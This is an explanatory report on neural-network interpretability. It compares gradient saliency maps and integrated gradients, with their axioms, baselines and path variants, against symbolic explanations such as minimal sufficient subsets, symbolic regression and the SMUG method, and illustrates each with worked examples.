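# Symbolic explanations of neural network outputs built from gradients, compared with integrated gradients

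## What it means to explain an output with gradients or with symbols

A neural network uses thousands to billions of learned numbers to turn an input, such as an image or a row of measurements, into an output, such as the probability that a tumour is malignant. Nobody can read the reason for an output directly from those numbers, so researchers compute explanations from the network. Many of their methods start from the gradient, which measures how the output responds to a small change in each input. Integrated gradients, a well-known example, averages gradients along a path and returns one importance score per input. Symbolic methods instead return a statement, which may be a set of inputs that is enough to keep the prediction or a short formula for what a neuron computes. Some symbolic methods also work from gradients, so they use the same derivatives as integrated gradients to produce a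 different kind of answer. Few published experiments compare the two directly, so much of the comparison relies on reasoning about what each method computes.

### The network as a function

After training, a neural network's weights are fixed, so the network is a function. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, write it as f: ℝᵈ → ℝ. It takes d real numbers and returns one score, which they read as the amount of evidence for a class. A threshold turns the score into a decision. In a classifier with two classes, the score is the logit, which can be any real number, and the sigmoid function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) converts it into a probability between 0 and 1. A logit of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a logit of 2 gives about 0.88.

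Explanations usually concern the logit, the score that the sigmoid converts into a probability. At a logit of 10 the sigmoid has a slope of about 0.00005, so every derivative of the probability is close to zero however much the inputs matter. *Closed-Form Interpretation of Neural Network Classifiers with Symbolic Gradients* (Wetzel, 2024) therefore removes the sigmoid from a trained classifier F(x) = σ(f(x)) and explains f. With more than two classes, softmax replaces the sigmoid, and the probability of one class can rise merely because the scores of the others fell. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) used the raw class score for that reason when searching for images that a network scores highly.

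Inside the network, each neuron adds up its inputs with weights and passes the sum through an activation function. The most common one in image networks is the ReLU, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which lets positive sums through and replaces negative ones with zero. Here is a complete network with two inputs and two hidden neurons:

f(x₁, x₂) = 3·ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) − ReLU(2x₁ − x₂)

At the point (1, 1), both ReLUs receive 1 and output 1, so the logit is 3 − 1 = 2. Both neurons stay active near that point, so the network equals the linear function x₁ + 4x₂ − 3 there. Its gradient, the list of partial derivatives (∂f/∂x₁, ∂f/∂x₂), is (1, 4). Raising x₂ from 1 to 1.1 adds 0.4 to the logit, and the same change in x₁ adds 0.1.

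Gradient-based explanations use derivatives with respect to the inputs, with the weights fixed, whereas training uses derivatives with respect to the weights, with the data fixed, to determine how to change the network.

The gradient (1, 4) describes the network only near the input where it was computed. If x₁ stays at 1 and x₂ passes 2, the second neuron switches off and the gradient jumps to (3, 3), so x₁ goes from mattering a quarter as much as x₂ to mattering equally. The ReLU has no derivative at the switching point. Wetzel observed computational artifacts in gradients near such points and built his networks with a smoother activation, the ELU. In a deep ReLU network, the number of jumps can, in the worst case, grow exponentially with depth. Samek and colleagues illustrate the effect with consecutive video frames of a weightlifter, where the gradient for the output "barbell" changes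 far faster from frame to frame than the prediction does.

### What a saliency map leaves out

A saliency map displays a score for each input over the input itself, usually as a heatmap on an image. Simonyan and colleagues started from the linear case, where a class score is a weighted sum of pixels and the size of each weight shows how important its pixel is. A deep network is not linear, but a first-order Taylor expansion approximates it near a given image with a linear function whose weights are the gradient. They took the absolute value of the gradient at each pixel, kept the largest across the colour channels, and drew the result as a picture. This takes one backward pass through the network. The maps also helped locate objects. Combined with a colour-segmentation step, they gave 46.4% error in a 2013 object-localisation challenge, compared with 29.9% for the winner, which did not limit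 itself to image labels.

A bright pixel in the map is one where a small change would raise or lower the score, but the map does not show which, because taking the absolute value discards the sign. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes a bright pixel as one that the network is "looking at", which is more than the calculation shows.

Even with the signs restored, a saliency map has a larger omission, because it ranks the inputs without showing how they combine. For example, the gradient of the sum x₁ + x₂ is (1, 1) everywhere, and the gradient of the product x₁x₂ is (x₂, x₁), which is also (1, 1) at the point (1, 1). The two saliency maps at that point are therefore identical, with both inputs tied. Yet if x₁ drops to zero, the sum falls from 2 to 1 and x₂ matters as much as before, while the product falls to 0 and x₂ no longer has any effect.

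Marcinkevičs and Vogt (2020), in *Interpretability and Explainability*, call functions like the sum additively separable because each input contributes through its own term. In the product, the inputs contribute only through their interaction. Heatmaps suit the additive case. They rely on what Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call the linearity assumption, which is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that their contributions are independent. This assumption is false for the product, but a reader cannot tell that from the heatmap alone.

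A gradient at a second point separates the two functions. At (2, 1), the sum still has gradient (1, 1), but the product has gradient (1, 2). The network's gradients therefore contain the missing information, but it is spread over many points, so much depends on how a method combines the gradients. Integrated gradients combines them along a path but still reports one number per input.

### Two senses of "symbolic"

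Researchers use the word "symbolic" for two kinds of explanation. In one, the explanation is a subset of the input features, found by solving a set of logical and arithmetic constraints. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, contrast this with attribution, which assigns a score to every feature. A subset answers a "why?" question because the prediction stays the same as long as those features keep their values. In their formal definition, a set X of features explains the prediction for an input v if every possible input that agrees with v on X receives the same prediction. If removing any single feature from X would break this condition, X is an abductive explanation.

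The definition gives the sum x₁ + x₂ and the product x₁x₂ different explanations at (1, 1). Let both inputs range from 0 to 1, and let the decision be positive whenever the score exceeds 0.5. Fixing x₁ at 1 keeps the sum at 1 or more, so x₁ alone is sufficient, and by symmetry so is x₂ alone. With x₁ fixed, the product can still fall to 0 if x₂ does, so its only explanation is both inputs together.

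For all but very small networks, this check needs software. An SMT solver is a program that decides whether a set of such constraints has a solution, and some versions also look for the smallest one. *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (2018) distinguishes two senses of "smallest". A set may be smallest because no member can be removed, or because no other set has fewer members, and the second kind can be far harder to find. How a method treats the inputs outside the set matters just as much. Létoffé and colleagues let them take every possible value. Sahoo, Venugopalan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Symbolic Methods using Gradients for Neural Model Explanation*, set them to zero and require only that certain first-layer neurons, chosen with integrated gradients, keep a specified fraction of their activation. Explanations from their method, SMUG, therefore don't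 cover other values that the excluded pixels might take.

In the other sense, a symbolic explanation is a closed-form expression, meaning a finite formula built from variables, constants and named operations. Makke and Chawla (2022), in *Interpretable Scientific Discovery with Symbolic Regression*, give the example of the force between two charges q₁ and q₂ at distance r. A linear model of the force is easy to read but almost certainly wrong, and a neural network can be accurate but doesn't show the relationship. The formula kq₁q₂/r² is both accurate and readable. It shows that doubling one charge doubles the force and doubling the distance divides it by four, wherever the charges are. A gradient at one point would give three numbers that are correct for small changes around that point.

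Symbolic regression is the search for short formulas that fit given data. The search program stores each candidate as an expression tree, with variables and constants at the leaves and operations such as addition or sine at the branching points, so x₁x₂ − 2x₃ is a tree of seven nodes. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl* (Cranmer, 2023) describes PySR, a program that begins with a population of small random trees. It repeatedly draws a few of them, selects one by fitness, and either changes a random part of a copy (mutation) or swaps branches between two trees (crossover); the new tree replaces the oldest one in the population. The program also periodically simplifies the formulas and tunes their constants. Since a longer formula can usually fit better, PySR measures complexity, by default as the number of nodes, and keeps the most accurate formula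 it has found at each complexity. *DeSyR* (2026) defines one formula as dominating another if neither its error nor its complexity is greater and at least one of them is smaller. The formulas that no other formula dominates form the Pareto front. The result is a list of formulas ranging from short and crude to long and accurate, from which a person or a selection rule must choose. Because the search problem is NP-hard, the best formula is not guaranteed to be on the list.

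### One prediction or the whole function

An explanation is local if it concerns one prediction and global if it concerns the function as a whole. Gradients, saliency maps and integrated gradients are local. A sufficient subset of the inputs is also local, even when its guarantee covers every value of the remaining inputs, because another image would need another subset. Wetzel aims for a global explanation, a formula that describes what a neuron computes over the whole range of the data.

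Formulas can also be local. SLIME, a method in the *SymTorch* software (Tan, Soubki and Cranmer, 2026), fits a formula to a network's outputs around one input. It extends LIME, which fits a linear function there. Both produce a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the network. In the two-neuron network above, the surrogate x₁ + 4x₂ − 3 is exact around (1, 1) but wrong once x₂ passes 2. A global formula would have to contain both ReLUs, and a simpler one would blur the two regions together. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) notes this risk for global surrogates in general.

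Gradients serve two unrelated purposes in this work, as evidence about the network and as a way to tune a formula's constants. Saliency maps, integrated gradients and Wetzel's method all differentiate the network with respect to its inputs and use the result as evidence. SMUG also uses the network's derivatives as evidence, but takes them with respect to the first layer's activations. Wetzel searches for a formula whose gradients point in the same direction as the neuron's at many data points, which this report calls gradient matching. LIME and SLIME use only the network's outputs. PySR uses gradients to tune the constants of a candidate formula, but these are derivatives of the formula's error and contain no information about the network beyond the data being fitted.

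When inputs are correlated, gradients can distinguish between formulas that fit the data equally well. Suppose x₁ equals x₂ in every example and the network computes x₁². A search that uses only the inputs and outputs from those examples cannot distinguish x₁² from x₁x₂ or x₂², since all three fit perfectly and are equally short. But the network's gradient at (1, 1) is (2, 0), which matches x₁² and rules out the other two, whose gradients are (1, 1) and (0, 2). The gradient provides this information because it measures the effect of changing x₁ alone, which never happens in the data. LIME and SLIME recover some of the same information by sampling artificial points around the input. They also avoid some of the noise in the network's gradient because they don't use it, as Samek and colleagues point out for LIME.

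### Faithfulness and interpretability

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation agrees with what the network computes, under a stated test. Jacovi and Goldberg warn against judging it by how convincing an explanation looks, and prefer to treat it as a matter of degree, because any explanation that simplifies a network loses something. Interpretability has no agreed definition, but Marcinkevičs and Vogt quote a common one from Doshi-Velez and Kim: "the ability to explain or to present in understandable terms to a human". Whether an explanation is understandable depends on who reads it. Cranmer remarks that a formula containing a dilogarithm, a special function, may look commonplace to a particle physicist and very strange to someone who studies fluids.

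Making an explanation easier to read can make it less faithful to the network. Raw gradient maps of image networks look grainy, and Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, argue that much of the grain reflects how the network behaves, because ReLU networks respond sharply to fine detail, sometimes to single pixels. They trained otherwise identical networks with smoothed versions of the ReLU, and the raw gradient maps became simpler as the activation became smoother. On their account, smoothing the map of an ordinary ReLU network after training gives a more readable explanation, but of a slightly different function from the one the network computes.

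The same conflict arises with formulas, since shorter expressions along the Pareto front are usually less accurate. *Context-Adaptive Inference* formulates the choice of a surrogate as minimising its disagreement with the network plus λ times its complexity. Whoever wants the explanation has to choose the weight λ. There is also no settled way to measure the disagreement. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the available measures of faithfulness rest on different assumptions, and their results can vary across tasks and models.

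## Integrated gradients: attribution by summing gradients along a path

An input can be responsible for a network's whole output and still have a gradient of zero. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate this with a network that has one input and one ReLU, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). The output is 0 at x = 0, rises to 1 at x = 1 and stays at 1 for every larger x, a flattening called saturation. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so a saliency map would show x as irrelevant, even though the output would be 0 if x were 0. Their remedy, integrated gradients (IG), sums gradients at many points between a reference input, called the baseline, and the actual input, so it includes the stretch where the output is still rising.

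Saturation is common in trained networks, as Sundararajan, Taly and Yan found in *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016). They gave an image classifier, GoogleNet, 30 photographs, gradually raising the brightness of each from black to its full level. The top class's score levelled off for every photograph, usually at about a fifth of full brightness. The scores before the softmax levelled off too, so the softmax alone does not explain the effect.

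In one photograph, which the network labelled "reflex camera" with a score of 0.9938, most of the pixels with large gradients were to the left of or above the camera. When the researchers blacked out those regions, the score rose slightly, to 0.9966, so the prediction did not depend on them. In darkened copies of the photograph, where the score was still rising with brightness, the largest gradients were on the camera itself.

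### The formula

Let F be the network's output, x the input and x′ the baseline. The attribution of feature i is

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the point x′ + α(x − x′) moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input. The integral is the average partial derivative for feature i along that line, and multiplying it by xᵢ − x′ᵢ gives a change in output. In the saturated example, with baseline 0 and input 2, the point is 2α. The gradient there is 1 while α is below 1/2 and 0 afterwards, so the average is 1/2. IG therefore attributes 2 × 1/2 = 1 to x, which is the whole rise in the output.

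For a real network, programs replace the integral with a sum over m evenly spaced points:

IGᵢ(x) ≈ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (1/m) × Σₖ₌₁ᵐ ∂F/∂xᵢ(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′))

Each point requires one gradient computation. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were usually enough to come within 5% of the integral, although a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. In the saturated example, five steps fall at 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2, where the gradients are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, so the sum is 2 × 2/5 = 0.8. Twenty-five steps give 0.96. Sundararajan and colleagues advise users to compare the total of the attributions with F(x) − F(x′) and take more steps if the two differ noticeably.

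IG and the gradient can give opposite signs for an input's effect. The two-neuron network from the first section, f(x₁, x₂) = 3·ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) − ReLU(2x₁ − x₂), has gradient (1, 4) at (1, 1). The line from the baseline (0, 0) to that input runs through the points (t, t). Until t reaches 1/2, only the second neuron is active and the gradient is (−2, 1). After that, both are active and the gradient is (1, 4). Each gradient applies to half the path, so averaging them gives attributions of −0.5 for x₁ and 2.5 for x₂, which add up to the logit of 2. Raising x₁ slightly at (1, 1) would raise the logit, but over the whole path x₁ lowered it by 0.5.

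### Three axioms and a proof

It is difficult to test whether such scores are right. In 2016, Sundararajan and colleagues blacked out the 5,000 highest-scoring pixels in each of 150 images, about a tenth of the image, and the class score fell further when the pixels were ranked by IG than by the plain gradient. On 100 photographs with hand-drawn boxes around the objects, the share of attribution inside the box was larger with IG in 82 cases. But the class score might drop simply because the network was not trained on photographs with thousands of missing pixels. A network may also make proper use of something outside the box, such as the leaf under a butterfly. Every test they could think of left it unclear whether a bad result came from the attribution method, the network or the altered images, so in 2017 they argued from axioms, properties that any attribution method ought to have.

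An attribution method satisfies *sensitivity* if, whenever an input and a baseline differ in exactly one feature and the network's outputs for them differ, it gives that feature a non-zero attribution. The plain gradient violates sensitivity in the saturated example.

*Implementation invariance* requires that two networks with the same output for every input receive the same attributions, even if their weights and layers differ. IG satisfies it because derivatives depend only on the function. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, which pass a score backwards through the layers using special rules, violate it. For example, ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)) and ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂)) are the same function built in two ways. At (3, 1), both methods give the two versions different attributions, whereas IG from baseline (0, 0) gives (1.5, −0.5) for each.

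*Completeness* requires the attributions to add up to F(x) − F(x′). The attributions are therefore in the same unit as the output, so a user can total them by group. When a drug-screening network scored one molecule, pairs of bonded atoms contributed 46% of the prediction score and all other pairs contributed −3%.

The proof that IG is complete starts with the function g(α) = F(x′ + α(x − x′)), the output at each point of the line, so that g(0) = F(x′) and g(1) = F(x). The chain rule gives g′(α) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∂F/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′)). By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the integral of g′ from 0 to 1 is g(1) − g(0), which is F(x) − F(x′). Integrating the sum term by term gives the attributions IG₁, IG₂ and so on, so they add up to F(x) − F(x′).

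IG therefore satisfies sensitivity. If only one feature differs from the baseline, the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero for all the others, so the feature that differs receives the whole difference in output. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, point out that the factor is essential here, because a complete method without it could attribute the difference to another feature.

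The 2017 paper's condition for the fundamental theorem, that the function be continuous everywhere and differentiable almost everywhere, is also too weak. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, give Cantor's staircase as a counterexample, a continuous function that climbs from 0 to 1 although its derivative is zero almost everywhere. Their version of the theorem requires a Lipschitz function, one whose slope between any two points stays below a fixed limit, that is also differentiable at almost every point of the path. Networks made of ordinary layers and ReLUs are Lipschitz, but they can fail the condition on the path. For example, max(x₁, x₂) has no partial derivatives anywhere on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), so IG is undefined there. IG is also unstable close to that line, since it gives all the credit to x₂ for the input (1, 1.001) and all of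 it to x₁ for (1.001, 1).

### What singles out the straight line

The three axioms do not determine IG, because other path methods also satisfy them. A path method integrates each partial derivative along a path from baseline to input, and IG uses the straight line. Lerma and Lucas illustrate the effect of the path using the function x₁x₂, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1). The attribution of x₁ is the area under the path within the unit square, and that of x₂ is the area above it. The diagonal splits the square in half and gives (0.5, 0.5). A path that raises x₁ to 1 before raising x₂ follows the bottom edge and then the right edge, leaving no area under it, so the attributions are (0, 1).

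To justify the straight line, Sundararajan and colleagues added three requirements. Linearity requires the attributions for a weighted sum of two networks to be the same weighted sum of the two networks' attributions. The dummy axiom requires zero attribution for any feature the function does not depend on. Symmetry requires equal attributions for two features if swapping them never changes the output and they have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline. They claimed that only path methods satisfy implementation invariance, completeness, linearity and the dummy axiom, and that IG is the only path method that preserves symmetry.

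Sundararajan, Taly and Yan acknowledged that averaging over several paths could also satisfy their axioms. The Shapley–Shubik method does this by switching features one at a time from baseline to input and averaging over every possible order. For min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3) with baseline (0, 0), IG gives (1, 0), since x₁ is the smaller value all along the line, and Shapley–Shubik gives (0.5, 0.5). They called preferring one result over the other "somewhat subjective". Their practical objection was that Shapley–Shubik takes too much computation, because the number of orders grows factorially with the number of features.

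Later work found errors in both parts of the claim. The part about path methods rests on a theorem by Friedman about sharing the cost of a project, in which costs never fall as demand grows and nobody's share is negative. Lundstrom and colleagues showed that the theorem does not apply to networks, whose outputs can fall as well as rise. If negative shares are allowed, paths that double back also satisfy the axioms. For the product x₁x₂, a path that loops once anticlockwise around the square before ending at (1, 1) gives −1 to x₁ and 2 to x₂. The total is still 1, but x₁ gets a negative score even though raising it never lowers the product. The part about symmetry fails because the axiom applies only when the two features start equal and end equal. Lerma and Lucas constructed paths that are straight in that case and curved otherwise, though they consider these artificial and see no reason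 to use them.

The repair requires another axiom, non-decreasing positivity, under which no attribution may be negative if the output never falls as features move from their baseline values towards their input values. Together with completeness, linearity and the dummy axiom, it limits the choice to weighted averages of monotone path methods, in which no feature reverses direction along the path. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, then use symmetry and affine scale invariance to single out IG among methods that use one monotone path. Affine scale invariance requires the attributions to stay the same when a feature changes units, say from Fahrenheit to Celsius, and the network is adjusted to match.

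Lundstrom and Razaviyayn also characterise IG by how it treats products of powers. With baseline (0, 0), IG divides the value of x₁¹⁰⁰x₂ in proportion to the exponents, so x₁ receives 100/101 and x₂ receives 1/101, whereas the Shapley value gives half to each. This rule and a continuity condition together determine IG for every function that has a convergent Taylor series. Whether to use IG therefore depends on whether such a division suits the problem. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn doubt that any one attribution method is best for everything.

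None of these axioms requires IG to show how features combine. On the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), IG gives the average (x₁ + x₂)/2 the same attributions as the product x₁x₂, (0.5, 0.5). Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledged this limit in 2016, using the example of a molecule that binds only if it has certain atoms and certain bonds between them. They wrote that importance scores "have no way to represent these interactions".

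### The baseline changes the answer

The product x₁x₂ at (1, 1) also shows how much the attributions depend on the baseline. From (0, 0), the line runs through (t, t), where the derivative with respect to x₁ is x₂ = t. The average of t from 0 to 1 is 1/2, and the same holds for x₂, so the attributions are (0.5, 0.5). From (1, 0), the line runs through (1, t). x₁ does not change, so its attribution is 0. The derivative with respect to x₂ is x₁ = 1 throughout, so the attribution of x₂ is 1. Both (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1) are complete, since each pair sums to 1 and the output is 0 at either baseline and 1 at the input. In the second result, x₁ gets 0 only because it has the same value at the baseline and the input, so the 0 does not show that x₁ is unimportant.

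Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that contains no signal and has a score near zero, so that the attributions divide up the prediction itself. For images they use black, and for text they replace each word's embedding (the list of numbers that represents the word inside the network) with zeros. A near-zero score alone is not enough, because someone could imperceptibly alter a picture of a microscope until its score for "elephant" is zero. If that picture were the baseline, the attributions would partly reflect the alteration.

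With a black baseline, a black pixel has xᵢ = x′ᵢ = 0, so the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero and the pixel's attribution is zero, however large the gradients are. Lundstrom and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a blackbird. A white baseline causes the same problem for white pixels. A TensorFlow tutorial that they cite averages the results from a black and a white baseline, so a black pixel gets half of its white-baseline score.

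### Noise and the attempts to reduce it

On photographs, IG often gives high scores to scattered pixels far from the object. Completeness does not prevent this, because positive and negative scores on irrelevant pixels can cancel in the total. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues, 2021) traces part of the noise to IG's straight-line path. In one of its examples, the output hardly changes over the last 70% of the path, yet the gradients there remain large. Gradients at neighbouring steps point in similar directions, so they accumulate in the scores of irrelevant pixels instead of averaging out.

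Several proposed fixes keep the straight path but change its endpoints. Sturmfels and colleagues tried blurred images and random noise as baselines. Expected gradients, by Erion and colleagues, draws baselines from the training images and averages the attributions, on the grounds that a plain black or white image is unlike anything in the data. Its attributions add up to the output minus the average output over the baselines. SmoothGrad adds random noise to the input several times and averages the resulting attributions. XRAI instead pools the pixel scores over segments of the image, so that a few extreme pixels matter less.

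Other methods change the path. Blur IG starts from a blurred copy of the photograph and gradually sharpens it, so it doesn't introduce a foreign baseline such as a black image. At each step, Guided IG moves only the pixels with the smallest gradients, by default the lowest tenth. This steers the path away from regions where irrelevant pixels have large gradients. Kapishnikov and colleagues, who proposed Guided IG, report that it did better than related methods in nearly all of their experiments. However, its steps for one image must run one after another, and linearity no longer holds in general, because two networks and their sum can each have a different path.

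*Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) connects random sampling of baselines to a weighting of gradients along a path. The aim is to get the stability of many baselines without a full run for each.

 

*Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) bends the path so that features change together according to a causal graph. The method keeps completeness, but implementation invariance, symmetry and linearity hold only under conditions on the graph and the method's surrogate. Implementation invariance was one of the two axioms called fundamental in the 2017 paper.

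*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of such methods, sorts the variants by whether they change the baseline, the path or both. It also covers Integrated Hessians, which uses second derivatives to score pairs of features. The mixed second derivative is 0 for the sum x₁ + x₂ and 1 for the product x₁x₂, so pair scores can be used to distinguish the two, which ordinary IG scores cannot. The result is still a table of numbers for one input, and its size grows with the square of the number of features.

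### A comparison with a decomposed network

Zimmermann and Loho (2026), in *Hidden Monotonicity*, split a trained ReLU network into two networks with non-negative weights, g and h, whose difference g − h gives the same predictions as the original. The split uses the identity ReLU(a − b) = max(a, b) − b. Both g and h are convex and never decrease when an input rises. A method called SplitCAM then computes heatmaps from the activations and adjusted gradients of g and h.

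The reported comparison of SplitCAM with IG, on 566 test images and two image classifiers, gave mixed results. On VGG16, the highest-scoring pixel lay on the object in 79.7% of images for IG and in up to 93.8% for SplitCAM. On ResNet18, the SplitCAM setting that was best at locating the object reached 97.2%, against 77.7% for IG, but it did worse on pixel flipping, which replaces pixels in order of attribution and measures how far the class score drops. Over the first 5% of pixels, it scored 0.081 and IG scored 0.167, where higher is better. Another SplitCAM setting matched IG on pixel flipping but was slightly worse than IG at locating the object.

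The set-up also favoured SplitCAM, since Zimmermann and Loho chose its layers and settings on 50 validation images but ran IG with a software library's defaults. One of their measures, Selectivity, looks unreliable, because a random heatmap scored better on it than IG did on both networks. SplitCAM produces heatmaps, so the experiment compares two attribution methods and does not test formulas or sufficient subsets.

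### From scores to rules

The 2017 paper also includes an early example of using IG scores to find symbolic rules. Sundararajan and colleagues trained a network to predict what kind of answer a question calls for, such as a number, a date or yes/no, and used IG to score each word. Many of the high-scoring phrases matched existing handwritten rules, such as "how many" for a number. Others, such as "total number", suggested new rules. One showed a fault in the network, which used the name "charles" as evidence for a yes/no question.

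When researchers applied the method to a chemistry network, several carbon atoms in one molecule all received a score of 0.0043 although they had different neighbours. The researchers traced this to a structural flaw in the network, whose single convolution layer did not pass on enough information about what each atom was bonded to.

In both cases, a person did the symbolic part. The rule "if a question contains 'total number', the answer is a number" holds only if the phrase is enough to make the answer a number whatever the other words are, and a high attribution does not establish that. SMUG, which applies IG to first-layer neurons, uses a constraint solver for part of this work.

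## The smallest sufficient part of an input: integrated gradients with a constraint solver

Integrated gradients ranks the pixels of a photograph, but the ranking does not show how many of the top pixels are enough to produce the network's label. A network that labels a photograph "macaque" might give the same label from the face alone, or only from the face and fur together. SMUG, which Sahoo and colleagues presented in 2021, combines integrated gradients with an SMT solver to look for the smallest part of the photograph that is enough.

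### The minimal-mask problem

A mask is a grid M of 0s and 1s with the same shape as the image X. The product M ⊙ X, taken pixel by pixel, keeps the pixels where M is 1 and sets the rest to zero. In its most direct form, the search for the smallest sufficient part is:

minimise Σᵢⱼ Mᵢⱼ, subject to f_c(M ⊙ X) > f_l(M ⊙ X) for every class l other than c

Here c is the correct class and f_c is its score. The sum counts the kept pixels, and the condition requires the network to label the masked image correctly. A solution is therefore sufficient only when the other pixels are zero, which is a weaker guarantee than an abductive explanation gives.

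With two inputs, a person can try every mask. One example is the two-neuron network from the first section, f(x₁, x₂) = 3·ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) − ReLU(2x₁ − x₂), at the input (2, 1). The network has a single logit, so the condition is that the logit stays above zero.

| Inputs kept | Masked input | Logit |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ and x₂ | (2, 1) | 3 |
| x₁ only | (2, 0) | −1 |
| x₂ only | (0, 1) | 0 |
| none | (0, 0) | 0 |

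Only the first row keeps the decision positive, so the smallest sufficient part is the whole input. An image of 784 pixels has 2⁷⁸⁴ masks, or about 10²³⁶, which is too many to list.

An SMT solver can rule out large groups of masks at once if the network is written as constraints. The code Google Research released for SMUG writes these constraints for the solver Z3. Each weighted sum becomes an equation, and each ReLU becomes an if-then rule that depends on the sign of the sum. The mask values are unknowns that must equal 0 or 1, and Z3 looks for an assignment with the smallest total.

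Sahoo and colleagues tried this on 100 images from MNIST, a collection of small handwritten digits. Their network was tiny by the standards of image recognition, with 784 inputs, one hidden layer of 32 ReLUs and 10 outputs, but Z3 still failed on most of the images. The paper's main text gives the number solved as 41, while its appendix gives 34 with a limit of 60 minutes per image. The appendix's results for each digit also add up to 34. The solved images took about 36 minutes on average. Z3 solved 8 of the 14 images of a 1, 2 of the 15 images of a 7, and none of the 19 images of a 0 or a 3.

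The if-then rules account for much of the solver's work. Each ReLU can be on or off, so 32 of them allow up to 2³² combinations, about 4.3 billion, and each combination makes the network a different linear function of the mask. A solver need not check them all, but in the worst case its running time grows exponentially with the size of the network. According to Sahoo and colleagues, earlier SMT-based work could handle networks of up to roughly 5,000 neurons.

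Looking for the smallest set of pixels that keeps the label has a problem that a faster solver would not fix. Like the photographs with blacked-out pixels in the previous section, a digit with most of its strokes missing resembles nothing in the training data. The network may label a few isolated pixels "4" for reasons that have little to do with how it recognises a complete 4. The search makes this worse because it keeps as few pixels as it can without changing the label, which is likely to leave an image very unlike a digit. Researchers call this the out-of-distribution problem, and Sahoo and colleagues illustrate it with the MNIST masks in their slides.

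Other methods search with less computation but don't remove that difficulty. Some let each mask value be anywhere between 0 and 1 and adjust the values by gradient descent, with a penalty on the size of the mask. These masks can contain artefacts, so the methods often add a second penalty that favours smooth masks, or use a coarse mask and enlarge it.

Sufficient input subsets (SIS), a method Carter and colleagues introduced in 2018, searches greedily. It removes inputs one at a time, always choosing the one whose removal leaves the network's confidence highest. It then restores them in reverse order until the confidence is back above a chosen threshold. The restored inputs form one sufficient subset. SIS then searches the remaining inputs for another, so it can return several subsets that share no inputs.

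With a threshold of 0.5 and removed inputs set to zero, SIS returns the same subsets as the abductive definition in the first section, both for the sum x₁ + x₂ and for the product x₁x₂ at (1, 1). In a larger network, SIS can miss the smallest subset because its order is greedy, and the network still has to classify inputs unlike its training data at every step.

### Moving the constraints to the first layer

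SMUG replaces the condition on the output with conditions on a few first-layer neurons. This helps because each first-layer neuron computes a weighted sum of pixels, which for a fixed image is a linear function of the mask values. In deeper layers, the mask's effect has passed through ReLUs and is no longer linear.

The first step is to find out which first-layer neurons matter. Let a be the list of their activations on the image and G the remainder of the network, so that G(a) is the output. SMUG applies integrated gradients to G, with all activations at zero as the baseline:

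IGⱼ = aⱼ × ∫₀¹ ∂G/∂aⱼ(αa) dα

At the input (2, 1), the two neurons of the small network have activations 2 and 3, and the rest of the network is G(a) = 3a₁ − a₂. The gradient of G is (3, −1) everywhere, so the first neuron gets a score of 2 × 3 = 6 and the second gets 3 × (−1) = −3. The scores add up to the logit of 3.

SMUG then keeps the k neurons with the highest positive scores. The ImageNet experiments used Inception-v1 (GoogLeNet), whose first layer has 112 × 112 × 64 = 802,816 neurons. With k = 3,000, SMUG keeps fewer than 0.4% of them.

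Each selected neuron contributes one constraint. If neuron j has weights wⱼ and constant term bⱼ, the constraint is

wⱼ · (M ⊙ X) + bⱼ > γaⱼ

The left side is the neuron's sum on the masked image, and the right side is a fraction γ of its activation on the original. With γ = 0.9 the neuron must keep more than 90% of its activation, while with γ = 0 it only has to stay above zero.

Z3 then minimises the number of 1s in the mask subject to these k constraints. For ImageNet, each mask value covers a patch of 4 × 4 pixels, which reduces the unknowns from 50,176 to 3,136 for an image of 224 × 224 pixels. That is still four times as many as in the MNIST test. But the constraints contain no if-then rules, and each involves at most nine patches, because a first-layer neuron takes its input from only 7 × 7 pixels. Choosing 0s and 1s to satisfy linear constraints can still be hard in the worst case,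 and a notebook in the Google Research code allows Z3 up to an hour per image.

The mask shows which pixels to keep without ranking them. To produce a heatmap, SMUG scores the pixels connected to the selected neurons using those neurons' IG scores. The notebook computes this map from the selected neurons alone, before the solver runs, and then multiplies it by the mask. The solver can therefore remove pixels from the map, but it cannot add any or change their order. Sahoo and colleagues call the map without the solver step SMUG-base and use it as a comparison.

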